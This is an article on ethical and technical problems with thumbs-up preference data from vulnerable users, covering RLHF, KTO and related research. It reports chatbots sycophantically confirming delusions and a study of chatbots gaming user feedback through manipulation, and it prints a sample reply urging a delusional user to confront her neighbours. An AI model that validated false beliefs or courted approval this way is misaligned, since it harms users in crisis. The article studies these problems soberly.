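# Ethical and technical problems with preference data collected from vulnerable users

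## How do users' ratings become training data, and which users are vulnerable?

Preference data are records of which answers people preferred or approved. AI developers use them to train chatbots and to choose between versions of a chatbot. Paid annotators supply part of the data by judging answers, usually to questions that someone else wrote. Users supply another part when they press thumbs up or thumbs down during their own conversations. Some of those users are suicidal, delusional or dependent on the chatbot. Training on their data poses a technical problem, because their approval may be a poor guide to what is good for them, and an ethical one, because they may be unable to consent to the use of what they wrote.

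In a hypothetical case, Dana has hardly slept for four nights and has come to believe that her neighbours send messages about her through the blinking lights of her router. When she describes the pattern to a chatbot, it replies that the timing is too regular to be chance and that she is right to trust her instincts. This is harmful validation, because it endorses a false account of events that could lead her to confront the neighbours. Telling her only that her fear was understandable would have been emotional validation. Dana feels believed for the first time in days and presses thumbs up.

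The company now holds the conversation, the answer and a label, and it may keep them longer than other chats. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, used conversations with thumbs ratings to look back over a year because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary ones.

Only a fraction of stored conversations is used for training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta selects conversations with its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's engineers first apply privacy and safety filters. They then thin out near-duplicates and adjust the rest so that no single character supplies more than 3% of the conversations and at least 10% are opening turns. Filters like these might not remove Dana's conversation, because she hasn't mentioned suicide or asked for anything dangerous.

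### From approval to a score

People can't rate every answer a chatbot gives, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would approve. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model learns from pairs. A person sees two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the picks to scores:

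P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

P is the probability that a person picks A, and r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give A a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *KTO*).

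The formula doesn't account for whether an answer is true or for the condition of the person choosing. If Dana had seen a careful answer beside the confirming one and picked the confirming one, her choice would have counted as much as anyone else's. It would also have affected other conversations, because the reward model generalises from each choice and gives slightly higher scores to similar answers in similar conversations. A single record has very little effect on the scores, but thousands that favour the same kind of answer can change them.

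The next step trains the chatbot against those scores. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, including the conversation so far, and y is an answer that the chatbot generates for it. E stands for the average over many prompts and answers, so the first term is the expected reward. π is the set of probabilities that the chatbot in training gives to possible answers. π_ref is the same for the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models differ. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers the chatbot in training gives, and it is zero when the two behave identically. β is a positive number that sets how heavily this difference is penalized. Without the penalty, training could produce text that scores highly but is ungrammatical.

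The optimal solution to this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives one confirming answer for every ten careful ones, the reward model scores the confirming answer one point higher, and β is 0.5. The ratio of confirming to careful answers is then multiplied by e², about 7.4, so the new chatbot gives about seven confirming answers for every ten careful ones. The penalty limits the size of this shift, whether or not the shift benefits anyone.

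The score also only approximates what people think, and it becomes less reliable when a model is trained hard to maximize it. Nie and colleagues report that in one of Meta's releases, the reward model preferred the new version to the old one 70.7% of the time on user traffic, well above the usual range, but only 43.7% of the time on internal traffic. In the live test, depth of engagement, a measure of how much active users used the product, fell by 2.9%. The team afterwards treated a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

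### What a single thumb can teach

Dana, though, saw only one answer and approved it. A paired choice has a built-in control because the same person judges two answers to the same prompt at the same moment. Even then, Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, the chosen answer is only better than the alternative and may still be wrong. A thumbs up on a single answer depends on the user's mood, the topic and the user's readiness to press buttons at all, as well as on the answer's quality, and it doesn't show whether Dana would have liked a careful answer just as much.

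Thumbs ratings therefore don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula directly, and developers have found two ways around this. One is to train a classifier that predicts the rating. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one at Meta on the heart emoji that users can attach to an answer. Their model reads up to ten turns of conversation and estimates the probability of a heart, which serves as a reward. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the product in the second week.

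Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, and these cluster in a few areas, including personal writing and what the team calls "AI bonding". The team raised the share of hearts to 10% in a training set of a million examples so that the classifier had enough to learn from. Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example, including answers to users who never react to anything. A small, self-selected group of users therefore defines what a good answer looks like, and emotional conversations make up a substantial part of what that group approves.

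The other way is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on single labels. Its name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses against a reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues start from an "implied reward", log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), which is positive when the chatbot in training has become more likely than the reference model to give that answer. Each labelled answer then has a value:

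- for an approved answer, λ_D · sigmoid(β(implied reward − z₀))
- for a disapproved answer, λ_U · sigmoid(β(z₀ − implied reward))

Training raises the average value. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the new and the old chatbot, so it measures how much the chatbot has changed in general. The algorithm estimates it with little computation by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same small batch. β controls how quickly the value levels off, and λ_D and λ_U are weights for approved and disapproved examples. Making Dana's approved answer more likely brings a gain only if the increase exceeds the general change. The chatbot therefore has to learn what is distinctive about the approved answer, which in Dana's case may well be the confirmation.

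KTO works well on this limited signal. On models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, it matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs. It evidently doesn't need many thumbs up, either. With one 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still did better than DPO after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the approved examples and adjusted the example weights.

The method is also somewhat resistant to bad labels. When an example's implied reward becomes extreme in either direction, its influence on training fades towards zero, so a label that contradicts everything else in the data tends to drop out. This helps with stray clicks, but it seems unlikely to help with Dana, because her approval doesn't have to contradict the other data. If other people in her state approve similar answers, their labels are consistent with hers, and the model learns the pattern.

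Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran KTO in a loop with simulated users. They collected conversations with the latest chatbot, trained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the process with the new version, so each round's ratings helped shape the answers that users rated in the next. They call users "gameable" if a chatbot can win their approval by harmful means, and by extension, approval won this way is gameable feedback. Dana's thumbs up fits this description, although no one set out to game it.

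### Annotators, written principles and AI judges

An annotator who read Dana's conversation would probably judge it differently, because annotators work from guidelines and have no wish to hear that the router is sending messages. In Meta's character pipeline, some annotators read real conversation histories and judge the last answer, so a user's conversation can feed into training even if the user never rated it. Other annotators chat with the character themselves and judge its answers as they go.

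Lambert mentions an open question, which he traces to the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should rate the answers. Having someone else rate them might reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or works against the user's interests. This is difficult in practice because a long conversation needs someone to carry it on in real time, and that person is the obvious choice to rate the answers.

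Annotators are expensive, and Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 as a small one. They also disagree with each other. When three annotators judged the same pairs of responses for Meta, reward models predicted the choice of a randomly picked annotator only about 60% of the time, compared with 71 to 73% on pairs where all three agreed. Han and colleagues also object that annotators following a company's guidelines may not want what ordinary users want. User ratings cost nothing, arrive continuously and track what keeps customers satisfied, so companies have a commercial reason to use them.

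Current training combines many signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company's rewards reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written principles (the Model Spec), and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals affect how the model behaves. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs data to a GPT-4o update, then withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. In the heart experiment at Meta, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7, safety had 0.3, and predicted hearts had 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

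Some of the other signals involve no human rating of the answer. AI judges compare answers in place of annotators, and developers generate training examples from written principles. Anthropic built synthetic training data from the situations in which Claude was most likely to be sycophantic about relationships. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Lambert says that people outside the companies don't know how much human and how much AI feedback goes into the newest models, so they can mostly only guess how much a thumbs up counts in any given chatbot.

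Meta's character team based its main reward on annotators' preferences because it found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering. It tried five user signals and kept two, the predicted thumbs up and the predicted chance that the user writes again within ten minutes. It used these only to choose training examples. The system generates several answers to a prompt, scores them, and keeps the best one if its score passes a threshold. Under the second signal, a frightened person who keeps typing at three in the morning counts as satisfied, even without pressing a rating button.

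### Ratings outside training

Companies also use ratings to help decide which version of a chatbot to release. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a random group of users and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old version. OpenAI looks at thumbs, choices between two side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. Meta's character team ran its tests for seven days, with about 10% of traffic in each group. A reward model can also stand in for the test. Across ten versions of Meta's assistant, the average predicted-heart score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. Han and colleagues suggest using this score, alongside other checks, to block releases that would do worse.

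Dana's thumbs up can therefore count in favour of a release even if the company never trains on it. Deleting her conversation from the training set would not undo that effect.

Research is a third use, and to find harm, researchers may need the same records that make bad training data. Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 rated Claude interactions to study how conversations that might distort people's beliefs or choices had changed over time, and how users rated them.

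### Vulnerability as situation and degree

For the purposes of ratings, a user is vulnerable if their condition or circumstances raise their risk of harm or weaken their ability to judge an answer or give consent. In *Elucidating the Concept of Vulnerability* (2009), the bioethicist Florencia Luna proposed describing vulnerability as layers that depend on the relation between a person and a situation, and that can be removed. Being a woman does not by itself make someone vulnerable, for example, but a woman in a country that denies reproductive rights has one layer of vulnerability, and poverty or illiteracy adds others. Luna criticised the long-standing practice in research ethics of listing vulnerable groups, such as psychiatric patients or minors. She argued that labelling a whole group makes vulnerability look like a fixed trait and invites stereotypes.

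The idea of layers suits chatbot users well. Dana had no relevant layer a week ago and may have none next month. She now has at least two, lack of sleep and a growing delusion, and a third if she has stopped talking to friends. A person diagnosed with bipolar disorder who is well and asks for help with a spreadsheet may have none that affects the rating. A filter based on diagnosis would discard that person's rating and keep Dana's.

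The classification in *Who's in Charge?* comes close to this in practice. It grades the user's vulnerability in each conversation from none to severe. "Mild" covers people under stress who are coping and have support. "Moderate" covers acute distress, major disruption or compromised decision-making, and "severe" covers cases such as an acute crisis or an imminent threat to safety. Conversations graded severe typically combined several problems, such as abuse, isolation and suicidal thoughts.

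Several kinds of vulnerability recur in the literature on chatbots. One is acute crisis, which *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) defines as a moment when distress overwhelms a person's capacity to cope, often with suicidal thoughts, self-injury or impaired functioning. People in psychosis or mania may instead feel certain or even elated, with no distress. Dependence on the chatbot develops more slowly. Sharma and colleagues found people who consulted Claude before almost every action, even asking whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations with marked reliance, the user's support system appeared to have collapsed, with no other help available or accepted.

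Youth is the hardest of the four to fit into Luna's scheme, because age is a fixed label for the time being, and companies treat it as one. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically moves anyone it estimates to be under 18, or who gives an age from 13 to 17, to a separate version with stronger protections. This rule is easy to apply, but it will cover many teenagers who are in no difficulty and can't distinguish them from those in crisis.

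### How many people

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The last column multiplies OpenAI's percentages by the 800 million weekly users that the technology newsletter Platformer reported at the time.

| Sign in ChatGPT conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
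| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. In the first row, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to measure, that it accepts some false alarms in order to miss fewer real cases, and that its estimates may change materially. The estimates also cover a single week, and because different people are in crisis at different times, the number affected over a year is probably much larger.

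Sharma and colleagues (January 2026) found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 Claude conversations (0.33%), using a sample of 1.5 million from December 2025. This rate isn't comparable to OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning, which is about half as large, because "severe vulnerability" covers much more than suicide, the two companies have different users, and OpenAI's figure counts people rather than conversations.

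The last difference, between counting users and counting conversations, can produce almost any gap on its own. If two of 1,000 users are in crisis, they make up 0.2% of users. If everyone has ten conversations a week and each of the two has one about the crisis, those conversations make up 0.02% of the total. If the two instead have fifty each, all about the crisis, the share is about 1%. Converting one kind of figure into the other requires knowing how much people in crisis talk to the chatbot, and neither company has given that number.

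Newer estimates are scarce. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, a November 2026 study of people who sought emotional support from chatbots, still uses OpenAI's 0.15% estimate.

The important figure for preference data is the share of ratings that come from people in crisis. It cannot be inferred from their share of users or conversations, because the people who rate are not a random sample. The hearts at Meta clustered in emotional conversations, and Sharma and colleagues caution that rated Claude conversations may over-represent problematic ones. In their rated sample, signs of vulnerability rose substantially between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether users had become more open about their troubles or whether more vulnerable people had started to rate. Another possible explanation is that, as models improved, fewer people pressed thumbs down over simple mistakes, so troubled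 conversations made up a larger share of those rated.

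## Why might a person in crisis prefer an answer that harms them?

If distress only made people press the wrong button now and then, developers could mostly ignore it. Suppose that a rating is the sum of three parts:

rating = v + b + e

Here v is how much the answer really helps the user, b is a bias shared by people in the same state, and e is the effect of accidents, such as a slip of the thumb, which raise the rating as often as they lower it. Statisticians call e random error and b systematic error. When n ratings are averaged, the accidents largely cancel, and their typical effect shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If accidents typically shift a single rating by one point, they shift the average of 100 ratings by about 0.1 and the average of a million by about 0.001. The bias doesn't shrink. A million ratings from people in Dana's state would give a very precise estimate of v + b, which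 a developer could easily mistake for v.

Psychologists have described several mechanisms that could produce such a bias. Their effects differ, since an anxious person may want comfort where a depressed person wants criticism. This difference doesn't protect users, because a reward model scores an answer in the context of the conversation and can learn to favour comfort for anxious users and criticism for depressed ones.

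### Heated states

The economist George Loewenstein argues that cravings, hunger, moods and pain, which he calls visceral factors, can become intense enough to make people act against what they see as their own interests. He also described a "hot-cold empathy gap", in which people in a calm state underestimate how differently they will feel and act in a heated one, and people in a heated state overestimate how long their present wishes will last. A man who asks a chatbot for a furious resignation letter late at night may sincerely approve of the letter and regret it the next morning.

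The experiments fit this case only in part. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* describes one in which smokers who weren't craving a cigarette underestimated how much they would value one when they were. The concern with a rating given in a crisis is the opposite error, made by someone already in the heated state. The other states the paper lists, including thirst, embarrassment and heroin addiction, also differ from a suicidal crisis. Arousal doesn't always make decisions worse, either. In the experiments in *Always Gamble on an Empty Stomach*, moderately hungry people did better than full ones on a gambling task with uncertain outcomes.

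A common hypothesis about suicide, which follows Loewenstein's logic, is that the person chooses immediate escape because later rewards have lost their value. Tsypes, McGuire and Dombrovski (2026), in *When to quit*, call the evidence for this mixed. They gave 277 middle-aged and older adults a game in which players could take a small reward at once or wait for a larger one. Waiting up to three seconds earned the most. A failed wait made everyone more likely to take the small reward on the next turn, and this effect was largest in the 87 people who had attempted suicide. Yet once they began to wait, they tended to wait too long, which impatience alone doesn't explain. A setback may matter more than the heated state itself, though a five-minute computer game can't settle how someone judges a chatbot's answer during a crisis.

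### Relief that brings the fear back

The evidence is more direct for reassurance. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) might ask a chatbot whether they could have hit a cyclist without noticing. The chatbot replies that they would certainly have felt it, and their fear drops. Because asking removed something unpleasant, the person becomes more likely to ask again, which psychologists call negative reinforcement. Many people also start to doubt the reassurance and want more of it, according to *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders*.

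For *Reassuringly calm* (2015), 153 people with OCD, 50 with panic disorder and 52 healthy volunteers described how reassurance affected them. Both anxious groups reported short-term relief, but then the discomfort and the urge to ask came back. The healthy volunteers reported no significant return of either. The study relied on people's memories of past episodes and did not randomly assign participants to receive reassurance or go without it.

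If chatbots have the same effect, a thumbs up records the relief but not what follows. Two users might also both approve of the same reassuring sentence even though it harms only one of them.

### Criticism that seems true

Depression may bias a person's ratings toward answers that criticize them. Psychologist William Swann's self-verification theory holds that people look for feedback that confirms what they already believe about themselves, because a stable self-image makes life feel predictable. If so, someone who feels worthless would look for criticism.

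Giesler, Josephs and Swann (1996), in *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression*, tested this on 73 people. They told each participant that two graduate students had written personality profiles based on the participant's questionnaires, and that there was time to read only one. Everyone saw the same two summaries, one describing a confident, happy person and the other an unhappy, insecure one. Among the clinically depressed participants, 82% chose to read the unfavourable profile, compared with 64% of those with low self-esteem and 25% of those with high self-esteem. The difference between the first two groups narrowly missed statistical significance, which isn't surprising for groups of 28 and 25 people.

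In *Is Identity Per Se Irrelevant*, Aiden Gregg (2009) accepts that depressed people choose criticism, but argues that they do so because they think it is true, not because they want to hear it. On this view, someone who is sure they are dull has no reason to consult a person who finds them fascinating, however pleasant that would be. Giesler and colleagues' own data are compatible with this. Across the groups, the more accurate participants thought the negative summary was, the more they wanted the full version, and depression made no separate difference once the analysis accounted for perceived accuracy.

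Later experiments give Swann's side some support. *Depression and the Adoption of Faux Depression Symptoms* describes a sham test in which researchers told some participants that depressed people see colours fade as they stare at them, and others that the colours grow stronger. The more depressed participants were, the more they tended to see the change they had been told was typical of depression, and a wish to be accurate didn't explain the effect. None of these participants were patients, but Arens and Stangier (2020), in *Sad as a Matter of Evidence*, studied 50 depressed patients and found that more than half deliberately chose sad music.

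The dispute matters less for preference data than for therapy, because a depressed user who approves "you're right, you let everyone down" produces the same label under either theory. But such a user might not press thumbs up at all, because people sometimes choose to read things they don't like. In an earlier experiment that Giesler and colleagues describe, people with negative self-views were upset by criticism and pleased by praise, but still asked for more criticism. Gregg also reviews experiments in which such people preferred a flattering evaluator when they had to decide quickly, and a critical one only when they had time to think. A user might therefore quickly give flattery a thumbs up, then ask a question that invites criticism. A company that trains on both thumbs and continued conversation, as Meta's character team did, could get contradictory signals from the same person.

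The preference for criticism also has limits. Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989) found that people with low self-esteem, like everyone else, would rather have feedback on their strengths. They sought unfavourable feedback only on what they saw as their weaknesses.

### Going over the same problem

A conversation can do harm even when no single answer in it is false or cruel. The psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the term co-rumination for when two people talk excessively about personal problems. According to *Problem Talk in Adolescence*, the pair go over the same problem again and again, speculate about it, encourage each other to continue and dwell on how bad it feels. Co-rumination brings friends closer but also predicts later symptoms of depression and anxiety.

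*Co-rumination mediates contagion of internalizing symptoms within youths' friendships* reports a six-month study of 274 pairs of friends in grades three to nine. Depressive symptoms spread from one friend to the other. Co-rumination, or repeatedly discussing problems together, accounted for part of the spread, but ordinary sharing of personal matters did not. The finding doesn't apply directly to chatbots, which have no low mood to pass on. But users might fall into the same habit with a chatbot, since it will discuss the same break-up repeatedly without getting tired or changing the subject.

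*Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms* presents evidence that these conversations can also protect socially anxious adolescents. The closeness they create is real and immediate, which complicates the ratings. A user who approves each reply during a long night of talking about problems is accurately reporting that the conversation felt supportive.

### When the illness changes the judgment

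In the cases so far, the person could in principle step back and see the problem. Psychosis and mania can make that impossible by taking away insight, the clinical term for a person's awareness of being ill and of which experiences are symptoms. Dana has lost insight about the router. She believes an answer that questions the messages is wrong, so she is rating it honestly when she gives it a thumbs down.

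People who have recovered from such episodes can describe the change. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that asked people with bipolar disorder about written instructions telling clinicians to overrule them during a future episode. Of the 565 who gave usable reasons, 82% favoured the idea, and nine in ten of those said illness distorted their thinking or decisions. One wrote: "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) explains that this choice can be rational because someone who knows how much damage mania will do may prefer to have trusted people enforce treatment, even though it will be traumatic.

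Another 12% rejected the idea, and 40% of those said their thinking when unwell was valid. The survey went to a charity's mailing list and under 6% responded, so those who did may be unusually interested in planning for illness. They were judging treatment and hospital care, not conversations with a chatbot. They could also draw on their experience of recovering from earlier episodes, which someone in a first episode does not have.

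### Emotional validation without endorsement

None of this means that a chatbot should be cold to Dana. Clinicians generally recommend emotional validation, and it doesn't require agreeing with her. Suppose she writes the next evening that the lights have started again, that she is terrified, and that she is going next door to make it stop. Two replies could begin in exactly the same way:

- "That sounds terrifying, and you've been dealing with it alone for days. You've spotted a pattern most people would miss. They need to know that you're on to them, so go over there and tell them it ends tonight."
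- "That sounds terrifying, and you've been dealing with it alone for days. I don't think the lights are about you. Routers blink whenever they send data, and going without sleep can make patterns feel full of meaning. Please don't go next door tonight. Who could come and be with you while you call a doctor?"

Both replies open by validating Dana's fear, but only the first endorses her account and her plan. If she gives the first a thumbs-up, the rating applies to the whole reply, so nobody can tell whether she liked the sympathy or the confirmation.

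*Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively* (Halldorsson and Salkovskis, 2017) makes a similar distinction, defining support as help in coping with distress and excessive reassurance seeking as an attempt to feel more certain of being safe from harm. Salkovskis and others have proposed helping patients move from seeking reassurance to seeking support, which acknowledges the distress without confirming the threat. But in the 2017 paper's interviews with 20 patients, those with health anxiety didn't report seeking support at all. Such a user may rate a reassuring answer above a supportive one even when the supportive one is better for them.

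### Satisfaction as a measure of care

Medicine has used satisfaction surveys for decades, sometimes to set doctors' pay, so it offers a partial test of how well patients' approval of their care matches its benefit to them. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), the best-known warning, used a national survey of American adults to compare each person's satisfaction in one year with what happened to them afterwards. The satisfaction score came from five questions, four about how often doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time, and one asking for an overall rating of care from 0 to 10.

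After adjusting for age, income, insurance, illness and earlier use of care, the researchers found that the most satisfied quarter of patients had 12% higher odds of a hospital stay than the least satisfied quarter and spent about 9% more on care. Among the 36,428 people with mortality records, the most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied over an average of 3.9 years (95% confidence interval, 5% to 53%). One proposed explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and drugs that do little good and some harm. Earlier research had found that doctors were more likely to provide such services, including advanced scans for acute back pain, when their pay depended more on patient satisfaction. Training a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings creates a worryingly similar incentive.

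Very ill people may report more satisfaction because they rely on their doctors and feel grateful to them, which could explain the link between satisfaction and death. When Fenton and colleagues left out people in poor health with three or more chronic diseases, the excess risk rose to 44%, which answers part of this objection. In *Satisfied to Death*, Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) suggested several other ways the study's method could have created a spurious link. In a commentary quoted on the forum MetaFilter, the physician Brenda Sirovich found it worrying that the effect on deaths was so much larger than the effect on hospital stays, since one would expect much of the harm to come through those stays. The two middle quarters also had almost the same death rate as the least satisfied patients, although a steady effect of satisfaction should have raised their rate too.

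However, a later study, described in the Center for Health Journalism's *Despite benefits, can patient satisfaction scores lead us astray*, found lower mortality and fewer readmissions at hospitals with higher satisfaction scores. Both results can be true. Well-run hospitals may treat people both kindly and competently, which would improve average satisfaction and outcomes together, but an individual patient can still be pleased to get a useless scan. The individual case is the relevant one for a reward model, because it has to learn which particular answers are good.

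American doctors feared that surveys about pain control would push hospitals to prescribe more opioids. Medicare responded by dropping the pain questions from its formula for hospital payments, starting in the 2018 financial year, although officials said they knew of no evidence that the survey had increased prescribing.

Psychotherapy is a closer comparison because it also consists largely of talk. Studies have generally found that clients' satisfaction is only loosely related to improvement in their symptoms. This is unsurprising for treatments such as exposure therapy for OCD. Patients have to face what they fear without the ritual or reassurance that would end the fear, so a useful session can be miserable.

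Still, pleasing patients and treating them well need not conflict. Fenton and colleagues note that doctors can refuse a request and keep the patient satisfied if they take the concern behind it seriously. This requires longer visits, but time is less of a problem for a chatbot.

### Harm that comes after the rating

Dana pressed thumbs up within seconds. If she confronts the neighbours on Friday and loses her flat a month later, nothing connects the loss to her rating. To correct it, she would have to recover, remember the conversation, find it again and change the rating.

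Harm can also build up over a conversation in which each reply looks reasonable. In *Is AI making your crisis worse*, the clinical psychologist Goichman-Magril (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study of 810 simulated conversations with nine models, in which supportive replies gradually reinforced mistaken beliefs or dependence. The worst cases involved psychosis and mania. When the researchers replaced one reply at the point of escalation with a more measured one, the rest of the conversation improved. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating on a single message can easily miss this kind of harm.

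Asking users again later would help only if enough of the harmed users answered, and few people rate anything, as the scarcity of hearts at Meta suggests. Suppose 1,000 people get a confirming answer and it harms 300 of them. A month later the company asks all of them whether the answer helped. One in ten of the 700 unharmed users replies, which gives 70 thumbs up. Many of the harmed users are in hospital, have stopped using the product or have died, so only one in a hundred replies, which gives 3 thumbs down. The company sees 96% approval for an answer that harmed 30% of users. With ten times as many users, the figure would still be 96%. Statistical corrections exist for missing data, but they need some information about the people who didn't answer.

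### What people in distress get right

Some judgments by distressed people are still useful, even though some of their ratings are biased. Most people feel ambivalent about dying, even in a suicidal crisis. *The Psychological Pathway to Suicide Attempts* cites a sample of 888 people who had attempted suicide, 85.4% of whom had felt ambivalent about wanting to die. Such a person may well sincerely approve of the answer that helps them get through the night.

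Many preferences also stay stable after serious illness. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. Five of the six preferences it measured, such as staying independent and being comfortable, held steady in at least 80% of them. The sixth, the importance of living longer, was stable in only 61%. These results are somewhat reassuring about most ratings, but they offer little reassurance about ratings from suicidal users, whose wish to live is in question.

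People with mental illness can also want hard truths. *Why have I not been told about this* reports a survey of 932 people with bipolar disorder, in which 88% wanted to plan their care for times when they would lose the capacity to decide, and most wanted to do so with psychiatrists. If Gregg is right, even the depressed participants who chose the unflattering profile were looking for the truth. They had a false idea of what it was, and a truthful answer with reasons might have suited them better than empty praise.

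Calm people tend to underestimate how much distress or pain changes what someone else needs, which can lead medical staff to give patients too little pain relief. A calm annotator reading Dana's conversation could make the same mistake and prefer a correct but cold answer that she would close at once. Halldorsson and Salkovskis compare telling families just to withhold reassurance to turning off the water for someone who washes compulsively, and note that it can cause strong distress. When a frightened user gives a thumbs down to a hotline number pasted under two lines of stock sympathy, the user may be rejecting help, or may be right that the reply didn't help.

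## Do users rate harmful validation highly?

Ordinary users often rate harmful validation highly. They are more likely to give a thumbs up when they rate conversations that could mislead them, and in experiments they prefer a chatbot that takes their side, even when it makes them less willing to apologise to someone they have wronged. It is harder to say whether people in crisis do the same, or do it more, because the studies with the best data didn't separate their ratings from everyone else's.

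### Ratings from real conversations

The largest body of evidence is the set of rated Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues assembled. It covers October 2024 to November 2025 and holds 563,612 conversations, about 43,000 for each month except the last, which was incomplete. A small Claude model set aside conversations with little personal content, such as pure coding, and a larger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of distortion:

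- reality distortion, where the chatbot could leave the user with false or unsupported beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion
- value judgment distortion, where the user hands moral verdicts to the chatbot, such as whether they are a good person
- action distortion, where the user hands over personal decisions, down to the exact wording of a message to a partner

The researchers speak of a conversation's potential for distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

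Dana's conversation would probably count as severe reality distortion. In one group of similar real conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of surveillance, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users came back repeatedly for more confirmation, and some asked "am I crazy?" In such cases, Claude mostly agreed with a false belief the user already held and seldom invented one.

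Across the whole rated sample, 79.8% of ratings were thumbs up. For all three kinds of distortion, the share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. The pattern held in every subject area, so people rating some subjects more generously than others, such as relationship advice over code, doesn't fully explain it.

Some conversations also contained signs that the distortion had actually happened. Users who had adopted a false belief wrote things like "you've opened my eyes", and their conversations again got more thumbs up than average. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of the belief, and most still held it. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values. Typically, they had sent a message Claude drafted, regretted it, and come back to write "it wasn't me". Conversations the classifier marked as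 moral judgments against the user's own values also scored low, but the researchers never found a confirmed example to check that classifier against, so this last result deserves little weight.

Users can evidently report harm through ratings when they notice it in time. Someone who regrets sending a text message knows within hours, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy has no reason to complain about the chatbot that confirmed it. Thumbs data will therefore tend to capture harms that users could have reported anyway and miss the ones they can't see.

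How much users prefer distorting answers is less clear, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful one. The definitions may also account for part of the result. The grading instructions for severe reality distortion include the condition that the user rarely pushes back, and the other two kinds of distortion depend on the user handing over judgment willingly. A user who argued with the chatbot and then pressed thumbs down would therefore be less likely to end up in the distorted group.

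Timing could account for a little more. The share of thumbs up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and distorting conversations became more common over the same period. If they were twice as common from June 2025 onwards as before, and users rated them like other conversations in the same month, their thumbs-up rate would still be about 80.7%. That is nearly a percentage point above the overall rate, because more of them fell in months when all ratings were higher. The published comparison uses the overall rate, so it doesn't remove this effect.

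The researchers also checked whether distortion rose in the months when a subject was popular. It did for mental health (a correlation of 0.92), but for software development the correlation was equally strong and negative. Quantities that drift steadily over fourteen months will correlate strongly whatever the cause, so these results add little evidence. Still, the share of thumbs up didn't fall, though it should have if users had noticed these distortions and disliked them.

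### The same preference in experiments

Experiments can give better evidence of cause because the researchers decide which answer each participant gets. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) reports three experiments with 2,405 American adults. Two of them had already appeared in an October 2025 preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

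In the first two experiments, participants imagined that they had written a Reddit post about a dispute, for example with relatives or housemates. Reddit users had judged the real author to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either took the author's side or agreed with the Reddit users. The first experiment also varied how warm the reply sounded, and in the second, some participants were told that a person had written it.

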